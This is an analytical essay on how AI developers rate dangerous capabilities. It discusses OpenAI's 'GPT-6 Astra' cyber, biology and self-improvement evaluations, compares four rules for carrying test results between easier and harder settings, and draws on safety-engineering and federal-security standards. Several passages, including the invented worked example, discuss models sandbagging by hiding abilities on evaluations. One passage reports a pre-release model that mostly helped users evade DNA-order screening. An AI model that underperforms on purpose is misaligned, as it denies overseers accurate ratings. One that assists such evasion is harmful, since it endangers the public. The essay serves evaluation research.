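Irregular, the outside tester, also found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, and Sol solved 34. FrontierCyber tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware, and Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. On ten longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol.

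But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite. A developer with only these results would have had a much weaker case for the Critical rating.

OpenAI's successes should count for more than Irregular's failures as evidence of what Astra can do at its best. The two teams tested different targets and may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". OpenAI let Astra search the web, while Irregular reported that its test environments had no access to the public internet. Irregular also used only seven challenges, and a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still have about a 6% chance of failing all seven if it had one attempt at each. Still, Irregular's results suggest that successes like those OpenAI found are far from routine.

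The weakest part of OpenAI's case is the word "many" in its definition. OpenAI's most detailed evidence covers one browser and one operating system, which it hasn't named because the flaws may not be fixed yet. To conclude that Astra can do the same to many hardened systems, OpenAI had to make a sideways transfer, which the asymmetric rule neither allows nor forbids. The results on other software make the inference reasonable, and wrongly concluding that Astra lacked this capability would have had serious consequences.

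The cyber benchmark results in *Path to Astra* also show more capability than an ordinary customer can get from Astra. OpenAI ran the benchmarks with the access it gives approved defenders, who get fewer refusals. This access level is appropriate for rating capability, but not for estimating how often ordinary users can get this kind of help.

### Why 78.05% was not enough for self-improvement

To measure AI self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Experienced researchers had needed hours or days to solve them. Astra solved 32 of the 41 (78.05%).

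OpenAI says this was below its indicative threshold for High but does not publish that threshold. It must be above 78.05%. If it were 80%, one more solved bug would have been enough. The small number of bugs also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If we treat them as a random sample of similar problems, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 88%. (An appendix to the card describes Astra's result as below the Critical threshold. That is also true if Critical is the higher bar, but the main text's comparison with High is the one that matters for the rating.)

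OpenAI chose debugging because it expects this skill to improve early. Debugging takes a lot of searching through code and results but does not require building new systems. If every model capable of High-level research can also debug well, then a model that falls short at debugging is not High. This inference is the contrapositive of downward transfer, and it fails if a model that debugs poorly can still speed up research in some other way, for example by proposing better experiments.

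Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at improving the training of a small language model. OpenAI says this does not show that Astra can design and run training at the scale of its leading models. This reasoning almost exactly follows the upward half of the asymmetric rule. In biology, OpenAI let success on easier tests raise the rating as a precaution, but in self-improvement it did not. This may be because Astra passed most of its biology thresholds but missed the one for debugging. Without the debugging number, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was equally cautious in both domains.

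The asymmetric rule, strictly applied, would have left this rating blank too. A blank might have led to the same safeguards as "below High", but it would have made clear that more testing could change the rating.

### How OpenAI rated the smaller models

OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card on September 22. It rated both models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but below High in self-improvement. Their predecessors had the same ratings.

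In biology, each model reached only two of the four thresholds for High. GPT-6 Sol just missed a third, with 79.2% on the tacit knowledge test. OpenAI still treated both as High, so passing three tests, as Astra did, is not required. Under the asymmetric rule, the written tests would not have supported a High rating for either.

GPT-6 Sol then took the four tests for Critical and stayed below every threshold. Luna did not take them because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High. OpenAI assumed that a model that does worse on the easier tests will not do better on the harder ones. That may not always hold, because the order of the models can change from one test to another. GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than Astra on two of the tests for Critical and worse on the other two. Skipping the tests was probably a small risk for Luna, since it would have had to beat all the larger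 models to reach any threshold.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated the two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, below Critical based on automated tests alone. Sol looked fairly close to Astra on ExploitBench, scoring 81.7% against Astra's 100%. The gap was much wider on the newer flaws, where Sol solved 5.5%, Astra solved 31.5%, and Luna solved none. On Sandbox Bench, Sol and Luna each broke into only one of the 22 targets. The last two tests were less demanding than the browser attack, but both models did badly enough on them to make ruling out Critical reasonable. A developer relying on ExploitBench alone might have rated Sol too high.

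### What changed with GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, less than eleven weeks after the first card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its ratings.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Luna | High | High | Below High |
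| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |

Two ratings went up with GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating in self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Sol was rated Critical in cybersecurity, up from High for GPT-6 Sol. The newer models may be better, so neither change shows that the September ratings were wrong. But a developer who had carried the old ratings over to the new versions would have missed both increases.

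The biology rating stayed the same. Mowshowitz notes that results on the tests for High fell slightly, while those for Critical improved a little overall. He worries that the model might recognise the tests and underperform, though he says this comes more from a general concern about sandbagging than from these scores. He thinks the model probably isn't Critical in biology, but he isn't confident. He would worry more if it were not already Critical in cybersecurity.

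Outside evidence suggests that biological ability changed little. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes gains on some tests and losses on others. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but it scored lower than its predecessor on World-Class Biology.

Its willingness to help changed much more. In one test, SecureBio asks a model to help get around the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested this way refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

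## Four transfer rules applied to the same thresholds

OpenAI's framework leaves it to judgment whether success on easier tests should raise a rating. A developer could instead commit to a rule before seeing results. We can compare possible rules by applying each to the same models, tests and threshold, and counting the mistakes.

Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it has a certain ability. Evaluators have one test for that ability and another for an easier one.

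| Rule | The developer rates a model as having the harder ability if it |
|---|---|
| Separate ratings | passes the harder test |
| Asymmetric rule | passes the harder test |
| Full transfer | passes either test |
| Trigger rule | passes the harder test, or passes the easier test and then a deeper retest |

Every rule except separate ratings also counts success on the harder test as evidence of the easier ability. The trigger rule treats a model as suspicious if it passes the easier test but fails the harder one. Evaluators then test the harder ability again with stronger elicitation, for example by training the model on a solved example.

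### The models and the tests

This section uses the 1,000 invented models from the earlier worked example. Of these, 200 have the harder ability and 590 have the easier one. Every model with the easier ability passes the easier test, and no other model does.

The harder test is much less reliable. As in the earlier sandbagging example, half of the models with the harder ability hide it and always fail. The other half pass 90% of the time, so 45% of all models with the ability pass. Of the models without it, 2% pass. The table gives expected numbers, so some are fractions.

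| Abilities | Models | Pass the easier test | Pass the harder test | Fail the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 190 | 190 | 85.5 | 104.5 |
| Harder only | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Easier only | 400 | 400 | 8 | 392 |
| Neither | 400 | 0 | 8 | 392 |

### Counting the mistakes

Separate ratings and the asymmetric rule give the same results in the harder setting because both use only the harder test there. They miss 104.5 + 5.5 = 110 of the 200 capable models and wrongly rate 8 + 8 = 16 models as capable.

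Full transfer misses only about six capable models, the ones that fail both tests. But it wrongly rates 408 models as capable: all 400 that have only the easier ability and eight that have neither.

The trigger rule sends about 497 models to a retest, of which 104.5 are capable and 392 are not. Suppose the retest detects 80% of the capable models and wrongly passes 2% of the others. It then finds about 84 capable models and misses 21. Another 5.5 capable models are never retested because they failed the easier test, so the trigger rule misses about 26 in all. The retest also adds about eight wrong ratings to the original 16, for a total of 24.

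| Rule | Capable models missed | Models wrongly rated as capable | Share of high ratings that are correct | Retests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 110 | 16 | 85% | 0 |
| Asymmetric rule | 110 | 16 | 85% | 0 |
| Full transfer | 6 | 408 | 32% | 0 |
| Trigger rule | 26 | 24 | 88% | 497 |

If no model hides its ability, the harder test catches 90% of capable models. Separate ratings and the asymmetric rule then miss 20, full transfer misses one, and the trigger rule misses about five. The number of wrong ratings stays the same. The trigger rule still needs 411 retests, so evaluators run about 27 retests for each capable model they find, compared with six when half of the capable models hide their ability. A developer confident that its models never sandbag could reasonably decide that the retests aren't worth running.

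The exact figures depend on invented assumptions, but the order of the rules does not. The trigger rule rates as capable every model that the asymmetric rule does, and full transfer rates as capable every model that the trigger rule does. Moving from the asymmetric rule to the trigger rule to full transfer can therefore only reduce the number of capable models missed and increase the number of models wrongly rated as capable.

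### What the retest has to do

If the evaluators only repeated the harder test, the models that hid their ability would fail again. The evaluators would find only about nine capable models, which had tried the first time and been unlucky, and the trigger rule would miss 101 capable models instead of 26. The retest therefore needs stronger elicitation, such as training the model on a correct solution from the same test, which worked in the auditing games.

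Barnett and Thiergart point out, however, that people can supply training examples for known software flaws but not for undiscovered kinds of attack. A model with abilities its evaluators lack could therefore fail the retest too.

Training can also teach a model something new. If this made 10% of the incapable models pass the retest instead of 2%, the trigger rule would wrongly rate 55 models. Some of those ratings might be correct, however, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model could train it in the same way.

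The trigger rule also relies on models showing their real ability in the easier test. Suppose every model that has both abilities and hides the harder one also hides the easier one. Those models would fail both tests and never be retested. The trigger rule and full transfer would then each miss about 100 capable models, hardly fewer than the asymmetric rule. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing an easier test that doesn't look like a safety test, such as ordinary programming work that needs some of the same skills.

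### What each mistake costs

Unnecessary safeguards have real costs. They can delay a release, restrict internal research and block legitimate users, including people who defend computer networks.

If we ignore the burden of retests, the trigger rule is the best of the four when missing a capable model is between about 0.1 and 18 times as bad as a wrong rating. Above 18, full transfer is better. It misses 21 fewer capable models than the trigger rule but produces 384 more wrong ratings, or about 18 for each extra model caught. If we count each retest as a tenth as bad as a wrong rating, the trigger rule's range narrows to between 0.7 and 16.

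For help with biological weapons, missing a capable model could easily be more than 18 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, which would favour full transfer. But if it is more than about 71 times as bad, skipping the tests and rating every model as capable is the better choice. A developer therefore needs a rough idea of the ratio to choose a rule, and knowing only that a miss is "much worse" isn't enough.

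The calculation also assumes that the 400th wrong rating does no more harm than the first, which is doubtful. Under full transfer, 60% of all models get the high rating, and only about a third of those ratings are correct. Staff and customers who see many harmless models under strict safeguards will probably press the developer to relax them, which would weaken the safeguards on dangerous models too.

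A developer can get most of the protection of full transfer without keeping its wrong ratings by giving models a provisional high rating until it retests them. It would at first protect the same 603 models that full transfer would rate as capable, which are the 106 that passed the harder test and the 497 waiting for a retest. The retests would later clear about 405 of the 497. Meta's provisional rating after success on simple hacking challenges works in much the same way.

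How long the provisional rating lasts depends on the retest. A retest may take only hours, as Astra's second browser attack did, but for laboratory uplift it could be another human trial. The Cambridge trial cost about $1.9 million, and a trial can take longer than the gap between two model releases. So in biology, the trigger rule with provisional ratings may in practice amount to full transfer.

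### What downward transfer buys

Downward transfer doesn't change any rating in the harder setting, so it can only be useful in easier settings. One benefit is that a developer who runs the harder test first could skip the easier one for the 106 models that pass. About 94 of them have the easier ability, so the developer would be right to assume it 88% of the time. But this saves only a tenth of the easier tests, which are usually the ones that take the fewest resources to run.

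Its greater benefit is that it covers settings nobody has tested. Evaluators can't build a copy of every poorly defended network, and a success against a well-defended one gives them a sensible default for the rest. This benefit is limited when models hide their abilities, however. In the example, the 94 models are only about one in six of those with the easier ability, and the developer still has no rating for the others.

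Transferring a rating down to an easier setting adds no protection where safeguards are cumulative, even if the rating is correct. It matters more where the easier setting needs its own safeguard. In biology, for example, a filter designed to stop experts from developing new threats might let through basic advice that only a novice would need.

A developer should not let downward transfer override a direct result. If evaluators have run the exact easier test, adding downward transfer would make 12 or 13 correct ratings wrong, because those models passed the harder test without having the easier ability.

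### Certified components in safety systems

Engineers use a form of downward transfer when they put a certified component into a less demanding system. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding. It also grades each component's systematic capability on a matching scale, from SC 1 to SC 4.

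*Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) explains that this grade measures confidence that a component is adequately protected against systematic failures, such as those caused by design mistakes. The grade applies only to a specified function, and only if people use the component as its safety manual instructs. For example, a temperature sensor might have SC 2 for measuring temperatures from 0 to 100°C to within two degrees. That grade would not cover measurements at 300°C, even in a system where a failure would do less harm.

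The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), which is industry guidance, recommends that certificates give a "maximum achievable" level. A component certified to SC 3 can therefore serve in a SIL 2 function if the function and conditions match. The association warns that the maximum may not be achievable in every safety function and advises buyers to check which hardware and software versions the certificate covers. The asymmetric rule has no such limits. An AI developer who followed the engineers' practice would transfer a success downward only between similar tasks and would recheck it for each new model version.

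Reeve explains that IEC 61508 also lets a group of components that back each other up count as one grade higher than the weakest of them. The limit is one grade, however many components there are, and engineers must show that a common cause is unlikely to make them fail together. When engineers validate a system, the standard recommends using field experience as evidence at SIL 1 to SIL 3 but advises against it at SIL 4.

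This only appears to support the asymmetric rule, because the two kinds of rating work in opposite directions. The dangerous mistake with a component is to grade it too high, since people may then rely on it when they shouldn't, whereas with a dangerous capability it is to rate it too low, since people may then fail to guard against the model.

Refusing to transfer a success upward, as the asymmetric rule requires, is therefore cautious in functional safety but can be careless at a frontier safety threshold. If a model has diagnosed simple illnesses correctly, a hospital should not assume that it can diagnose rare ones, because patients would suffer if it could not. But if a model has broken into poorly defended networks, its developer has good reason to prepare for attacks on well-defended ones.

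### Reasons to avoid the harder test

If a blank rating requires no extra safeguards, skipping the harder test is the cheapest choice under the asymmetric rule. None of the 1,000 models would then get a high rating, and all 200 capable ones would go without extra safeguards. Running the test would add safeguards to 106 models, along with the cost and delay. Separate ratings create the same incentive to skip the test.

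Full transfer mostly removes that incentive, because any model that passes the easier test gets the high rating anyway. But the developer gains nothing by running the harder test on those models, so it never learns which of them have the ability. The developer also has a reason to skip the easier test or make it harder to pass.

The trigger rule with provisional ratings gives developers a reason to run the harder test, since they can remove the extra safeguards only with strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. But they also have an incentive to run that test badly. If the retest detected the ability in 40% of the capable models it was run on instead of 80%, the developer would clear about 42 more dangerous models and save money on elicitation. Outside evaluators or a published minimum standard for elicitation would help, because the developer would no longer decide alone how thorough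 to be.

A similar problem arises in functional safety, where a manufacturer can ask an assessor to leave out the part of the standard that is hardest for its product to meet. The 61508 Association gives the example of a level sensor that relies on software. If the manufacturer wants the software requirements left out of the assessment, the association advises the assessor to issue only a report and no certificate. By the same principle, a developer who had not run the harder test could not rate a model below the threshold.

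The association also explains that such a principle is hard to enforce because the standard does not regulate certificates, anyone can issue one, and certification "does not have the best reputation". Enforcement is even harder for AI. Developers usually rate their own models, so a rule against rating untested models works only if someone else can enforce it.

### The high-water mark in federal security

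*Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), published in 2004 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out how US federal agencies rate their computer systems. For each type of information on a system, an agency judges whether the harm would be low, moderate or high if someone disclosed it, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. For each of these three dangers, the whole system then gets the highest rating of any information on it, which NIST calls the high-water mark.

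One of NIST's examples is the control system of a power plant that supplies a military base. The system holds sensor data and routine administrative records.

| | Disclosure | Alteration | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative records | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system, by the high-water mark | Low | High | High |
| Whole system, after the managers' review | Moderate | High | High |

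The managers raised the disclosure rating because an intruder might learn how the system itself works, and the ratings for the two types of information did not reflect that risk. The high-water mark is a minimum, and people can set the rating above it when they see a further risk.

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) describes a second step, in which agencies take the highest of the three ratings as the impact level of the whole system. This level determines which set of security controls they start from. The power plant's system would be high-impact. NIST's reason is that one kind of breach usually leads to the others. For example, an intruder who can read passwords may soon be able to alter data.

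The high-water mark gives the administrative records strong protection because they share a system with the sensor data, without implying that they are equally sensitive. Full transfer, by contrast, treats success in one setting as evidence of ability in another. The high-water mark only spreads ratings that people have already made, so if the plant's managers had forgotten to rate the sensor data, the mark would have been low for all three dangers.

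The high-water mark makes sense for safeguards that protect the whole AI model, such as security for its weights. But raising GPT-6 Astra's biology rating to Critical because the model is rated Critical in cybersecurity would treat a shared safeguard as evidence of a shared ability. It would also lead to filters designed for a biological capability that OpenAI had concluded the model lacked.

*Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), keeps the three ratings separate for the federal systems that matter most to national security. The committee's reasons are that separate ratings let agencies choose controls more precisely and leave them with less to adjust afterwards. It keeps the ratings separate even though it assumes that skilled attackers are targeting these systems and may already be inside. Its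 choice suggests that reducing the ratings to the single highest one has serious drawbacks even where security matters a great deal.

### When a developer may lower a rating

A later failure doesn't cancel an earlier success. If a model has broken into a well-defended network, a failure on the next one shows only that the model isn't completely reliable. The developer should lower a rating that rests on a demonstrated success only if the model has changed or the success turns out to be flawed, for example because the model had memorized the answer or attacked a weaker version of the target.

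A provisional rating is easier to lower because nobody has seen the ability. In the example, a model waiting for a retest has a 21% chance of having the harder ability. If it fails the retest, that chance falls to about 5% (21 of the 405 models that fail). Whether 5% is low enough depends on the harm the ability could cause. A second retest by the same method may not lower the chance much, since it would probably miss the ability in the same 21 models. Evaluators, like engineers who combine components, have to consider whether a common cause could make all their tests miss the ability.

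A lowered rating also depends on conditions that can change. If a rule-out assumes that only evaluators can fine-tune the model, it no longer holds once someone steals the weights, as Barnett and Thiergart warn. A developer who lowered a rating because the model failed tests should raise it or repeat the tests if the weights leak or the developer decides to publish them.

As a more limited option, NIST's guidance lets an agency relax a particular safeguard without lowering the system's overall rating. Suppose a system is rated moderate-impact because disclosure would do moderate harm, while loss of access would do little. The agency may relax controls that only keep the system available if a risk assessment supports the change and it does not weaken the protection of security-relevant information. The agency must record its reasons, and the responsible officials must approve them.

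An AI developer could do the same. If stronger tests cleared a model in biology but not in cybersecurity, the developer could relax the biology filters and keep the strict security for the weights. It would also have to check that the filters did not protect against anything else. However, NIST's procedure relies on internal approval, which is a weaker check for a company that profits from relaxing its safeguards.

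### Ratings where evidence is missing

Under FIPS 199, an agency can mark disclosure as "not applicable" for a particular type of information, such as the text of a public website. But a whole system must be rated at least low for each of the three dangers, because every system contains something worth protecting, such as the programs that run it. A developer could similarly require minimum safeguards for every domain where a model has no rating.

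Leaving a rating blank also omits what evaluators do know. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a scheme that gives each released version of an AI agent zero to seven "stripes" for how well its developers have built in reliability and safety. If assessors can't check a requirement that would decide the level, they report the level as undetermined and give a range. They did this for 12 of the 30 public agents they assessed. No agent could get more than two stripes without evidence from actual runs.

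Naik and colleagues treat the confirmed level as a lower bound, which is cautious for their purpose because stripes are a reason to trust an agent. For a dangerous capability, the developer should report the range in the same way but choose safeguards to match its upper end. Outsiders would learn more from "Undetermined, between High and Critical" than from a blank or from a precautionary Critical rating, which they might mistake for proof that the model has the capability.

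The range must allow for evidence that evaluators haven't seen. When Naik and colleagues had the same evidence judged again, 27 of 30 agents got the same result. When they changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 did. The judges were language models, and the scheme is new and unvalidated, so these figures may not carry over to capability ratings. Still, repeating an assessment with the same tests could make a developer too confident in a rating that different tests would change.

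Some settings will remain untested because a realistic test would be too dangerous or too slow. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a method for such cases that draws on the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, then estimate the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, each of which may span a factor of ten. They also write down their evidence and assumptions, because Wisakanto and colleagues think AI risk assessments too often rely on selective testing and unstated assumptions.

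With this method, a developer that transferred a finding upward would have to publish its estimate of what share of models with the easier ability also have the harder one, and the source of that estimate. Critics could then dispute the number. The weakness is that broad bands may not settle a decision. If a developer will accept at most a 5% chance that a model has some ability, an estimate of 1% to 10% doesn't determine the rating, and the developer still has to choose safeguards in the meantime.
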